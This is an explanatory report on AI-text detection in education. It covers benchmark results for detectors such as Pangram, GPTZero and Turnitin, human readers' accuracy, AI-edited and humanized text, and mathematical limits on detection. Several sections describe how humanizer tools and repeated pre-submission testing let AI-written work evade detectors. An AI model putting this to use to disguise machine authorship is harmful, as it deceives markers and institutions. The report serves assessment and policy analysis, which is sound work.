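Detectors do worse on writing unlike their training data, and Baidya and colleagues found that the size of the drop depends on the detector's design. Their March 2026 benchmark used two collections of answers. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's on everyday questions, finance, medicine and other subjects. ELI5 pairs answers from a Reddit forum with Mistral-7B's.

Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, here 0.5. These detectors all trained on HC3:

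| Design | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 | Accuracy on HC3 | Accuracy on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (transformer) | 0.999 | 0.974 | 97% | 80% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (transformer) | 0.991 | 0.876 | 89% | 57% |
| Small network that reads short word sequences | 0.999 | 0.830 | 99% | 71% |
| Classifier using hand-built style features | 0.999 | 0.863 | 99% | 73% |

On the new collection, DeBERTa still ranked most AI texts above most human ones, but its verdicts were little better than chance. Its average score for human answers had risen to 0.85, so it flagged most of them. The two designs in the bottom rows instead missed roughly half of the AI answers. An unfamiliar kind of assignment can therefore make a detector flag more human work, as well as miss more AI work. A university could check for false positives by running its detector on essays from before ChatGPT, if it has kept any.

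The two collections are fairly similar, since about 69% of the HC3 questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, although different models wrote their AI answers. Changing only the model reduced performance less. On HC3 questions, RoBERTa kept an AUROC of at least 0.976 for answers from five models that were not in its training data, but its AUROC fell to 0.858 on ELI5 questions answered by one of those models.

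Detectors based on perplexity had no training collection to overfit to, and their AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.93 on both collections. Most trained detectors varied more between the collections but were more accurate on the kind of material they were trained on.

Baidya and colleagues used small or old models and no commercial detectors, so their error rates do not apply to Pangram or Turnitin. Their RoBERTa results help explain why the free detector failed in the Chicago test. The same type of network worked well when trained on ChatGPT's answers but very poorly when trained on GPT-2's, which suggests that training data matters more than the network's design.

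### Human readers

Lecturers often believe they can recognise AI writing. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) tested this without telling the markers. In summer 2023 the researchers created 33 fake students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to at-home exams in five psychology modules, for which real students submitted 1,134. Some exams required four answers of up to 200 words, and others a 1,500-word essay. The researchers used one standard prompt for each format and did not edit GPT-4's wording.

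Markers reported concerns about four of the 63 scripts, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of those reports, and flagged none of the essays. On average, the undetected scripts scored a little more than five percentage points higher than the real students' work, or just over half a degree class. In the final-year module, however, the AI scripts ranked towards the bottom, but there were only three of them. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, which makes the comparison of marks less reliable.

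The markers knew about ChatGPT, which was widely covered in the news, and the department had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the module, or cited references that did not support the claim. The exam software had no built-in detector, and because marking was anonymous, the markers could not compare a script with the same student's earlier work.

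Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found almost the opposite. They paid freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by humans or AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and half were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro. In the first batch, four readers who rarely or never used LLMs for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is what guessing would produce. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used LLMs for writing, and who received no training or feedback, recognised 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%.

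Those five then judged 300 articles, including some that software had paraphrased or humanized. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, which o1-pro had written. Pangram came close, with a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 2%, while GPTZero detected 85% and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human-written articles. The five noticed formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and words that the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant". The inexperienced readers tended to treat any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and assumed that people make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines.

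Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the task. Markers at Reading were grading psychology work, and only about 5% of the scripts were planted. Markers who suspected a script but didn't report it were counted as having missed it. Russell and colleagues asked their readers only to look for AI, in batches where half the articles were AI-generated, and a wrong answer harmed nobody.

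The four inexperienced readers showed, though, that searching is not enough without experience. Professional readers of student writing seem to fall between the two groups. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers how likely it was that each of 100 essays was AI-written. The officers' ratings had an AUROC of 0.70, with GPTZero's verdicts as the answer key. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) summarises a 2025 test by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

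A lecturer who uses chatbots daily might do much better, but the near-perfect result came from five people voting together. Individually, the experienced readers wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human articles. One missed every humanized article. Another, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Russell and colleagues had also looked for good readers, recruiting four people with backgrounds similar to that of someone who did extremely well in a first trial. They paid each reader $2 per text, so five readers for a class of 200 would cost $2,000 per assignment.

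### Work that the tests leave out

Most of this evidence concerns English prose of a few hundred words or more. Coursework also includes quiz answers of two or three sentences, which give detectors little to measure. On Amazon reviews of under 50 words, GPTZero missed up to 13% of one model's output and wrongly flagged 3% of the human reviews, while Pangram missed up to 1.5% and wrongly flagged 2%. Originality.ai did not score some passages this short. Even the 200-word answers in the Reading exams would each fall below Turnitin's 300-word minimum.

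None of the main tests included computer code or mathematics. Weber-Wulff and colleagues mention an early study by Wang and colleagues, who found ChatGPT's code even harder to detect than its prose. This is plausible because a programming language allows fewer ways to express the same thing. A standard proof or calculation allows even fewer, so two honest students may write nearly identical lines.

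These tests also include no texts in languages other than English. The closest evidence comes from Weber-Wulff and colleagues, who had human-written texts in seven other languages machine-translated into English. The 2023 tools correctly classified 69% of these, compared with 94% of the texts the researchers wrote in English. The difference may reflect the translation software more than how well the tools would work on Czech or Spanish.

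Accuracy is harder to measure on real student drafts, because since late 2022 researchers have rarely known for certain who wrote them. They can measure false positives on essays from before then, as Isley and colleagues did, but to measure misses they usually have to generate the AI texts themselves. Those texts are normally written entirely by a machine, whereas more students in the HEPI survey had edited generated text than had used it unedited.

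## What happens when AI text is edited or disguised?

The tests described so far mostly measured how well detectors could tell human writing from machine writing, but many students hand in a mixture of the two. Some write a draft and have an LLM rephrase it, while others start from generated text and edit it themselves. Students who want to hide the AI's share can also use a humanizer.

### Human text that AI has rewritten

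Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, compared AI editing done openly with concealed AI writing. They collected 642 abstracts of published English-language papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 dated from 2013 to 2015, before LLMs could have helped, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new versions of each: one rewritten from the abstract alone, one rewritten with the full article as context, and one written from the article alone.

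Pangram and GPTZero scored every version from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag:

| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64% | 80% | 38% | 49% |
| Rewritten with the article as context | 80% | 82% | 45% | 51% |
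| New abstract written from the article | 97% | 97% | 84% | 85% |

Neither detector flagged any of the older originals, so Gemini's wording caused the flags on their rewritten versions. The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because some of their authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent chemistry originals and 27% of the recent theology originals. Text with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, which may explain some of this difference. But Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the field's normal prose probably doesn't fully explain it.

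The researchers then ran every version through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. Afterwards, Pangram flagged between 1.5% and 3.4% of the AI rewrites, and GPTZero flagged about 4%. GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose LLM that they also tried as a detector, still flagged most of them, but it had flagged 47% of the 2013–15 originals too. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest AI editing now carries a "higher sanction risk than humanizer-assisted evasion". They see a catch-22 for institutions, which can either ban all AI editing and deny help to multilingual and inexperienced writers, or permit some of it and enforce the limit with tools that flag permitted use but miss disguised use.

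The comparison is fair as a point about policy, but it combines two different kinds of error. Flagging an AI-polished human abstract is a correct detection if the rules ban AI, and a false accusation if they allow polishing. Karr and colleagues warn against reading the two rates as one table of errors. The humanizer also made the difference regardless of who wrote the original. Once the polished human abstracts had been humanized, the detectors flagged only 3% to 4% of them too. Without the humanizer, the detectors flagged abstracts written from scratch by Gemini more often than polished ones. The study therefore supports the claim that using AI openly is riskier than hiding it, at least with this humanizer, but it does not show that students who polish their own work are at more risk than those who submit raw chatbot output.

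The study's design limits how far its results apply to coursework. The texts were abstracts averaging about 180 words, which is too short for Turnitin to process. The researchers told Gemini to make each text read better and to make at least some changes, so even the lightest version could replace much of the author's wording. They used only one rewriting model and one humanizer, and did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their original meaning.

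Milder editing seems much less likely to be flagged as AI. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) studied peer reviews of research papers, because many conferences let reviewers polish these with an LLM but not generate them. They had LLMs improve the grammar, flow and clarity of reviews from 2017 or earlier while preserving the content, and discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI, and GPTZero 3.4%. The rates for LLM translation were similar, but edits of the kind that Grammarly makes did not cause reviews to be labelled as AI. A student who only accepts grammar corrections therefore seems much less likely to be flagged than someone whose work has been rewritten like Karr's abstracts.

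### Why a test on generated text can mislead

Open detectors based on word probabilities differ in how rewriting affects them. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started with 1,800 news articles, stories and web pages written by humans. For each one, four small open models wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own text. Perrone and Romano set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human originals.

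| Share detected at a 1% false positive rate | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated text | 91% | 94% |
| AI-generated text, rewritten by the same model | 78% | 83% |
| Human text, rewritten by AI | 31% | 15% |

A good result on generated text is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will handle a student's own draft after an LLM has rewritten it. One plausible reason is that the rewrite keeps the human author's facts, names and order of ideas, which are harder for a model to predict than its own. But the models changed the human texts much more than they changed their own, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of who wrote the original from that of how heavily the model rewrote it. The four models were also far smaller than those behind the chatbots most students use.

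At thresholds meant to limit false accusations to 1%, Binoculars flags 15% of AI rewrites and Fast-DetectGPT flags 31%. Binoculars therefore misses 85% of violations if a course bans AI rewriting, while both detectors' flags are false accusations if the course allows it.

Hybrid editing also made detectors extremely unreliable in *Trusting AI to Detect AI*, the best evidence from student work. The paper covers 13 detectors and more than 280,000 samples of coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and code.

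Turnitin reports the percentage of a text that it estimates AI wrote. Lucky Atamhenwan, a Central Queensland University academic who also founded an AI company, tested these percentages on 81 essays whose true AI share was known, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). Some essays were entirely human, some came entirely from ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and the rest were mixed. Turnitin flagged none of the human essays, but its percentages for the mixed ones were consistently wrong. The score was often too high when an LLM had written 15% to 40% of the words, and was too low when the true share was 70% to 100%.

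Turnitin's reporting rules may explain part of the first error. The company shows no number below 20%, so any number it shows for an essay that is 15% AI-written must be too high. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that the scores did rise with the amount of AI writing, and that artificially mixed essays might not behave like real submissions. Both points are reasonable, but a lecturer who allowed up to 30% AI text still could not have used these percentages to enforce the limit. Turnitin has since changed how it scores English text.

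### Labels for degrees of AI help

Vendors have responded to mixed authorship with graded labels. Pangram 3.0 labels text as fully human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or fully AI-generated, and GPTZero has a "mixed" class. Karr and colleagues reduced each product's output to a single score, so their results do not show how often these labels would have been right.

Pangram's version uses a method called EditLens. According to Saha and colleagues, the developers measure how much the AI changed by comparing the edited text with a parallel human version. They then train a network to estimate the amount of change from the edited text alone, because a teacher who receives an essay does not have the unedited draft.

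Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested two openly available EditLens models. The researchers, from Boston University, had three LLMs edit 1,000 human documents in 31 ways, from correcting grammar to adding detail. They compared EditLens with a simple classifier that used 14 measures of style, such as how varied the vocabulary was. The figures are AUROCs:

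| Distinction | Larger EditLens model | Style measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI-generated | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Human or AI-edited | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| AI-edited or AI-generated | 0.85 | 0.98 |

EditLens was very good at recognising that an AI had edited a text, but weaker at telling an edited human text from one that an AI had written entirely, which is the distinction misconduct cases usually depend on. The style measures were better at the second task and weaker at the first, because AI editing changes a text differently from AI generation. AI-generated documents had a much more varied vocabulary than human ones, while editing increased variety only slightly and mainly lowered the proportion of content words such as nouns and verbs. Averaging the two scores worked well for both distinctions (0.94 and 0.99). This suggests that graded labels can still improve, though the test used Wikipedia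 pages, Reddit posts and similar texts instead of student essays, and the open EditLens models may differ from Pangram's current product.

Saha and colleagues tested the commercial labels directly. These are the results for human reviews that an LLM had polished:

| Label | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 3% |
| Mixed | 22% | 86% |
| Human | 75% | 11% |

Pangram and GPTZero make the worst error, a false accusation, at about the same rate, but they differ on most other results. A conference that banned all AI help and acted on both "AI" and "Mixed" labels would miss three-quarters of these polished reviews with Pangram, but only about a tenth with GPTZero. If it allowed polishing and acted only on "AI" labels, either product would wrongly accuse about 3% of the reviewers who had polished their work. For Pangram, that rate ranged from 0.5% when GPT-5 did the polishing to 5.5%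 when a Qwen model did.

These reviews averaged about 350 words, and Pangram mostly scored each as a single block. A long essay has several blocks, so Pangram would have to make the same mistake repeatedly to wrongly label the whole essay as AI. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, but one writer's style could cause the same error in every block. Saha and colleagues had no data on this.

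Labels are least informative when an LLM writes up a person's ideas. In another condition, the LLM received the main points of a human review, about 160 words on average, and expanded them to around 680 words. Pangram labelled 93% of the expanded reviews as AI, and GPTZero 89%. Those labels are defensible as judgements about the wording, but the assessment of the paper came from a human reviewer, and in many courses a student's own assessment is most of what the marker wants to measure. The University of Kentucky's *AI Detectors* similarly warns staff that a score cannot show whether AI generated a paragraph or cleaned up one the student had drafted.

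A newer research method, *MixDetect* (2026), estimates AI editing word by word. Its overall score is the share of the text that the AI edited multiplied by the intensity of the editing. An essay with light AI edits to 80% of its text, at an intensity of 0.25, scores 0.2, as does an essay with 20% of its text completely rewritten, at an intensity of 1. The first student probably had help with phrasing, while the second may have pasted in a paragraph. A teacher could see this difference in a map of the edited words, but not in the overall score. In the developers' own tests, the overall score rose after further AI editing, fell when people edited AI text, and barely changed when people edited human text.

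### How companies sell humanizers

Most humanizers are web services where users paste in text, and many are themselves LLMs. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) reports that two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's store of customised chatbots were humanizers in January 2025. Undetectable AI claimed more than 22 million users by March 2026 and promises a refund if a detector flags its output.

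Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes how companies advertise these tools to college and high-school students in TikTok and YouTube videos, some of which aren't labeled as ads. They promote typing simulators, which fake a document's writing history, in the same way. Many honest students also pay $10 to $20 a month for tools that scan their work before they submit it, because they fear a false accusation.

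Some companies serve both sides. Grammarly offers professors a tool that analyses how a student wrote a document, while its app can also generate text, make it sound more human, and replace phrases that might set off a detector. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Grammarly's owner, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end". She wants teachers to accept that people will write most future texts together with AI, which would also benefit her company. An opinion article in Times Higher Education, *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, objects that these products prompt students to revise whatever sounds like AI, whereas revision used to mean reconsidering arguments and tightening evidence.

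### What humanizing does to a text

Masrour and colleagues, who all worked for Pangram, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and sorted them by output quality. Eight preserved the tone and complexity of the original. Four kept the meaning but made the writing worse. The other seven often produced nonsense, including invented citations and strings of question marks. GPT-4o was also used to choose the more fluent version of 25 passages per tool, the original or the humanized one. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best group, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. Undetectable AI was in the worst group, with typos and prose at "an elementary school level", so the abstracts that escaped detection in Karr's study might not have passed as academic writing, although the product has changed since Masrour's study.

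Fluent output can also contain new errors. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked whether 11 commercial humanizers preserved specific details. A public leaderboard had run all 11 on the same 33 AI-written texts in October 2026. A program extracted numbers, dates, names and passages in quotation marks from each original and looked for them in the rewrite. Twenty of the originals contained at least one such detail, and each tool changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts.

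Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, and many of those were sample phrases or terms, not quotes from real people. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. The checker was strict enough to count "twenty years" as an alteration of "two decades", but it missed a change from advice to rest for two or three days before an event to advice to take it easy the day before. Only AI systems validated the checker, and 20 texts per tool is a small sample, so the ranking of individual tools means little. The general finding is more reliable because it held for all 11 tools and, at lower rates, for a different set of texts from September.

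Unlike a detector's score, a wrong date or an altered quotation is something concrete a marker can check. But these errors are not evidence of humanizing, since students also misquote sources and copy numbers incorrectly on their own.

Wang and colleagues found a weak tendency for tools that evade detectors better to distort the text more, but it was not statistically reliable. Some tools did badly at both evading detectors and preserving the text.

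### Detection rates after humanizing

The published detection rates for humanized text differ enormously, even for the same detectors:

| Test | Text before humanizing | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues | AI-written academic essays | 97% (experimental version) | 35% |
| Saha and colleagues | AI-written peer reviews | 93% | 87% |
| Karr and colleagues | AI-rewritten or AI-written abstracts | 2–3% | 4% |

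Saha and Karr both used Undetectable AI. In Saha's test, Pangram labelled 45% of the humanized reviews as AI and another 48% as mixed, and the table counts both as detections. The October leaderboard also covers Undetectable AI. For each humanizer, Wang and colleagues averaged the probability of human authorship that seven commercial detectors assigned to its output. The averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, and Undetectable AI had the lowest, meaning that detectors rated its output the least likely to be human. In a study published only two months earlier, its output had almost completely escaped detection.

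The studies used texts of different genres and lengths, and different versions of the products. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. Given this disagreement, Karr's figure of 4% or less should not be used as a general estimate of how well humanizers work. Saha's much higher figures should not be used that way either, since GPTZero did far worse against another humanizer in the Chicago test.

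A humanizer can also make an honest writer's text more likely to be labelled as AI. GPTZero labelled 3% of Saha's polished human reviews as AI before humanizing and 66% afterwards, while Pangram's rate hardly changed. A student who uses an LLM only to polish their own essay, and then humanizes it as a precaution, may therefore increase their risk of being flagged.

### How detectors and humanizers respond to each other

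Masrour and colleagues trained Pangram's detector on humanized text. They bought one-month subscriptions to humanizers, ran both human and AI essays through them, and added the results to the training data with the original labels, so a humanized human essay still counted as human. This teaches the network to ignore the humanizer's changes and detect what remains of the AI's writing. If they had humanized only the AI essays, the network could have learned to treat any trace of humanizing as proof of AI authorship.

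The results at each detector's normal threshold look like a clear success:

| Detector | AI essays detected | Humanized AI essays detected | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96% | 35% | 1.5% |
| Pangram's model before this training | 100% | 73% | 0.3% |
| Pangram's model after it | 100% | 97% | 3.4% |

The last column shows that the retrained model flagged human essays more than ten times as often as the old one. When Masrour and colleagues instead set every detector to a 5% false positive rate, the old model detected 96% of the humanized essays and the new one 98%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the new model flagging more text of every kind. Training on all the humanizers, including the bad ones, raised the false positive rate to 6%. These results are for an experimental model from early 2025, and Pangram's later versions have done much better on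 human text. Even so, a vendor that announces better detection of humanized text should also publish its new false positive rate.

Other vendors have made similar updates. In August 2025 Turnitin announced that its software could detect changes made by the leading "AI bypassers", its name for humanizers (press release published by Scoop, *Turnitin Rolls Out Expanded Capabilities To Combat AI Bypassers*). In *Detecting AI-Humanized Text*, GPTZero's Thomas claims that his company's detector is the best at recognising humanized text. The results above give that claim little support, although they do not cover GPTZero's latest version.

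Humanizer companies can then adjust their products after testing them against the updated detectors. Public leaderboards speed this up by publishing the output of 11 to 14 humanizers each month, along with scores from five to seven commercial detectors. Humanizer companies learn which detectors still flag their output, and detector companies get free examples of text they miss. New LLMs also change what detectors have to recognise, and some of the imitations in Epoch AI's test escaped detection without any humanizer.

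Disguising AI text from one detector can make it easier for another to detect. Wang and colleagues ran an open humanizer on AI rewrites of US government texts. The humanized versions were harder to detect for Jev, a general-purpose decision model whose AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86, but easier for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. Jev still did best overall, but at its normal threshold it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI, which rules it out for use on students.

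### Testing before submission and checking again later

Students have a large advantage because they can test a text before submitting it. If a detector flags it, they can change it and try again, and the institution sees only the version that passed. If a detector catches 90% of humanized texts and each new version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 65%. Real attempts are not independent, because versions of the same essay resemble each other, but any detection rate measured on first attempts will still overstate how often the detector catches a persistent student.

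This advantage is smaller if the student cannot use the institution's own detector. Karr and colleagues measured how far Pangram and GPTZero agreed beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.50 to 0.54 before humanizing and 0.20 to 0.22 afterwards. A pass from one detector is therefore a poor guide to the other's verdict on an individual text, except when a humanizer almost always defeats detection. An institution could make testing harder by not announcing which detector it uses, but an accused student would then find it harder to challenge the result.

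The institution has a different advantage because submitted work cannot change. A humanizer may defeat the detectors available when the student uses it, but the university can keep the essay and run it through a better detector years later. The possibility of a later check might deter some people who are submitting a doctoral thesis or applying to a licensed profession.

Re-examining stored essays has limited practical value, partly because every new check produces new false positives. If a university checked 50,000 of them with a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of human work, it could flag up to 250 honest students, some of whom would have graduated. By then they may have deleted their drafts and forgotten how they wrote the essay, which would make it harder to defend themselves. A university would also need stronger evidence to revoke a degree than to ask a current student about an essay.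 For ordinary coursework, students' ability to test their text against a detector before submitting it probably matters more, since it affects the submission immediately and takes little effort.

Stored work is more useful for measuring AI use than for punishing it. Turnitin, for example, could run its latest detector on its essays from 2023 and 2026. That would make its comparison over time fairer, and nobody would have to accuse a student based on the results.

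## Is there a limit in principle to detection?

Every error rate given so far belongs to a particular product, and a later version might do better. In 2023 two teams, both mainly from the University of Maryland, worked out how well any detector could do with only the finished text. One team proved an upper limit, and the other replied that the limit matters much less for long texts. Both results are mathematically correct, so the disagreement is about which better describes a student's essay.

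### Total variation distance

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that AI produces a text in the set and the probability that a human does. For example, if 30% of AI essays and 12% of human essays use the word "crucial" at least three times, the difference for that set is 0.18. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both.

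A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set of texts, namely the ones it flags. The AI source's probability of producing a text in that set is the detection rate, and the human source's probability is the false positive rate. The difference between them therefore cannot exceed TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

This limit holds however the detector works and however much training data it has. Schnell (2026) expresses it as an error rate in *Who Wrote This?*. If half of all texts are AI-written, even an ideal detector misclassifies ½(1 − TV) of them, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text. At a TV of 0.2, that is 40%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

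### The Sadasivan bound

A detector's false positive rate and detection rate both depend on its threshold. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the two rates at every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The area under the curve is the AUROC used in earlier comparisons. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

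Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the inequality into a limit on the area:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

No ROC curve can rise above a line that starts at height TV on the left and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The region of the square above this line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula for the maximum AUROC. For a TV of 0.2, the triangle's area is 0.32 and the AUROC is at most 0.68.

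| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters more for misconduct cases, because the AUROC averages over all false positive rates, including those no university would accept. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI-text detection in Russian, makes the same point about any setting where a flag leads to an accusation. To catch 90% of AI text while flagging only 1% of human text, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

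These figures are upper limits. Sadasivan and colleagues show that the best possible detector reaches the AUROC limit exactly for some pairs of sources but falls below it for others.

### Is AI writing converging on human writing?

The bound severely limits detection only if TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, but acknowledge that this is hard to verify because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible essays. As evidence, they found that larger versions of a small neural network came closer to an artificial language whose probabilities they knew. They also sorted all tokens into five groups and estimated the distance between human web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The estimated distance fell as the model grew.

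Neither experiment shows much about current chatbots. Replacing tokens with five group labels discards nearly all of the wording, so two sources can have similar labels even when their full texts are easy to tell apart. GPT-2 also had no chat training, and that training seems to produce many of the patterns that detectors pick up in today's models.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) takes the pessimistic argument furthest. It says detection will work only until models' output comes close enough to the distribution of human text, and it treats that convergence as the goal of training. That fairly describes the initial training on human text but not chat training, because the answers people prefer need not resemble what a typical person would write. Companies could build models that imitate ordinary writers more closely, but models will not necessarily do so just because they improve.

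### Small differences add up

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but disputed the conclusion that detection is impossible when TV is small. One sentence may contain very little evidence of its source, but a detector can combine the evidence from many. If the sentences are independent and the two sources differ at all, TV for the whole text approaches 1 as the text gets longer.

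Suppose some feature of style appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV for one sentence is 0.2. To see what happens over many sentences, it helps to use another measure, the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC). For each possible outcome, multiply the two sources' probabilities and take the square root, then add up the results:

BC = √(0.6 × 0.4) + √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.98

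BC is 1 for identical sources and 0 for sources with nothing in common. Unlike TV, it simply multiplies across independent sentences, so n sentences have an overlap of BCⁿ. TV is always at least 1 minus this overlap:

TV over n sentences ≥ 1 − BCⁿ

The table compares this guaranteed minimum with the actual values in the example. At about 20 words per sentence, a 600-word essay has 30 sentences and a 4,000-word essay has 200.

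| Independent sentences | Minimum TV (1 − 0.98ⁿ) | Actual TV | AI texts an ideal detector catches at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 3% |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 96% |
| 200 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | over 99% |

So a difference that is almost useless in a quiz answer becomes nearly conclusive in a long essay. This is consistent with Sadasivan's bound, which still applies if total variation is measured over the whole text. Schnell explains that the bound describes what happens as the sources move closer together, while the other result describes how much evidence a detector can gather from the difference that remains.

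Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of sentences needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the value for one sentence. Halving TV therefore quadruples the required length. But some differences add up much faster. If one AI sentence in five contained a phrase that no human ever used, TV for one sentence would again be 0.2, yet 30 AI sentences would almost certainly include the phrase, and TV for all 30 together would exceed 0.99. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) states the general rule that TV for the parts does not determine TV for the whole, even approximately. Detection also depends on whether the evidence consists of many faint tendencies or a few telltale habits.

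Their experiments support the general claim. The AUROC of a simple word-frequency classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two independent samples from the same source instead of one. Several real detectors also did better on longer passages.

### Sentences in an essay are not independent

Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account with many posts. An essay is different because its sentences share a topic, an argument and the writer's mood that day. Sadasivan and colleagues raised this objection in a later version of their paper, adding that a teacher can hardly ask a student to write several essays for one assignment.

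When sentences depend on one another, a longer text may add little evidence. Suppose a 100-sentence essay has ten-sentence paragraphs, and the feature appears in either every sentence of a paragraph or none. The essay then contains only ten independent pieces of evidence, and the guaranteed TV falls from 0.87 to 0.18. Real essays are not this repetitive. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent sentences and found that detection remains possible but requires longer texts. How much longer depends on the strength of the dependence, which nobody has measured for student essays.

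### Editing can shrink the gap or close it

The argument from length also assumes that the difference per sentence stays the same, but rewriting can reduce it in every sentence. If the feature appeared in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, BC would be about 0.995. A hundred sentences would then guarantee a TV of only 0.39, and it would take about 400 to get back to 0.87.

Even unedited AI text contains sentences that a person could easily have written. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found exact matches between human and AI sentences in all four collections they examined. In their model, if a share α of an AI text's sentences look human, the number of sentences needed for detection grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². If half the sentences look human, a detector needs four times as many.

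In all these cases a long enough text still reveals its source. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, found the exact point at which it stops doing so. Their model drops the assumption of independence, since each word may depend on a fixed number of previous words, and it allows for many different human writers. Edits replace a share ε of the AI's words. Detection becomes impossible at any length once

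ε ≥ 1 − 1/R

where R describes how much the AI overuses its most overused word, compared with the human writer it most resembles. If the AI is never more than 1.5 times as likely as that writer to choose any word in any context, R is 1.5 and the limit is one third. The same arithmetic works in the sentence example. Replacing a third of the AI's sentences with ones that lack the feature lowers its frequency from 60% to 40%, exactly the human rate. Below the limit, both error rates fall towards zero as the text gets longer.

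This is a worst case, because reaching the limit requires perfectly chosen edits based on full knowledge of how both sources write. A student who changes words by instinct would remove much less of the evidence. The ideal detector is just as unrealistic, because it requires knowledge of the range of human writing and the amount of editing.

The theory did suggest a practical improvement. In a detector that averages over words, a few very unusual edits can outweigh the evidence from the rest of the text, so Li and colleagues limited how much any one word could count towards a human verdict. The limit raised Binoculars' detection rate by 27 percentage points, at a 5% false positive rate, when they randomly replaced 20% of an AI text with human passages. Detection of edited text can therefore still be improved somewhat, although the benefit varied with the detector and the type of edit.

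### There is no single human distribution

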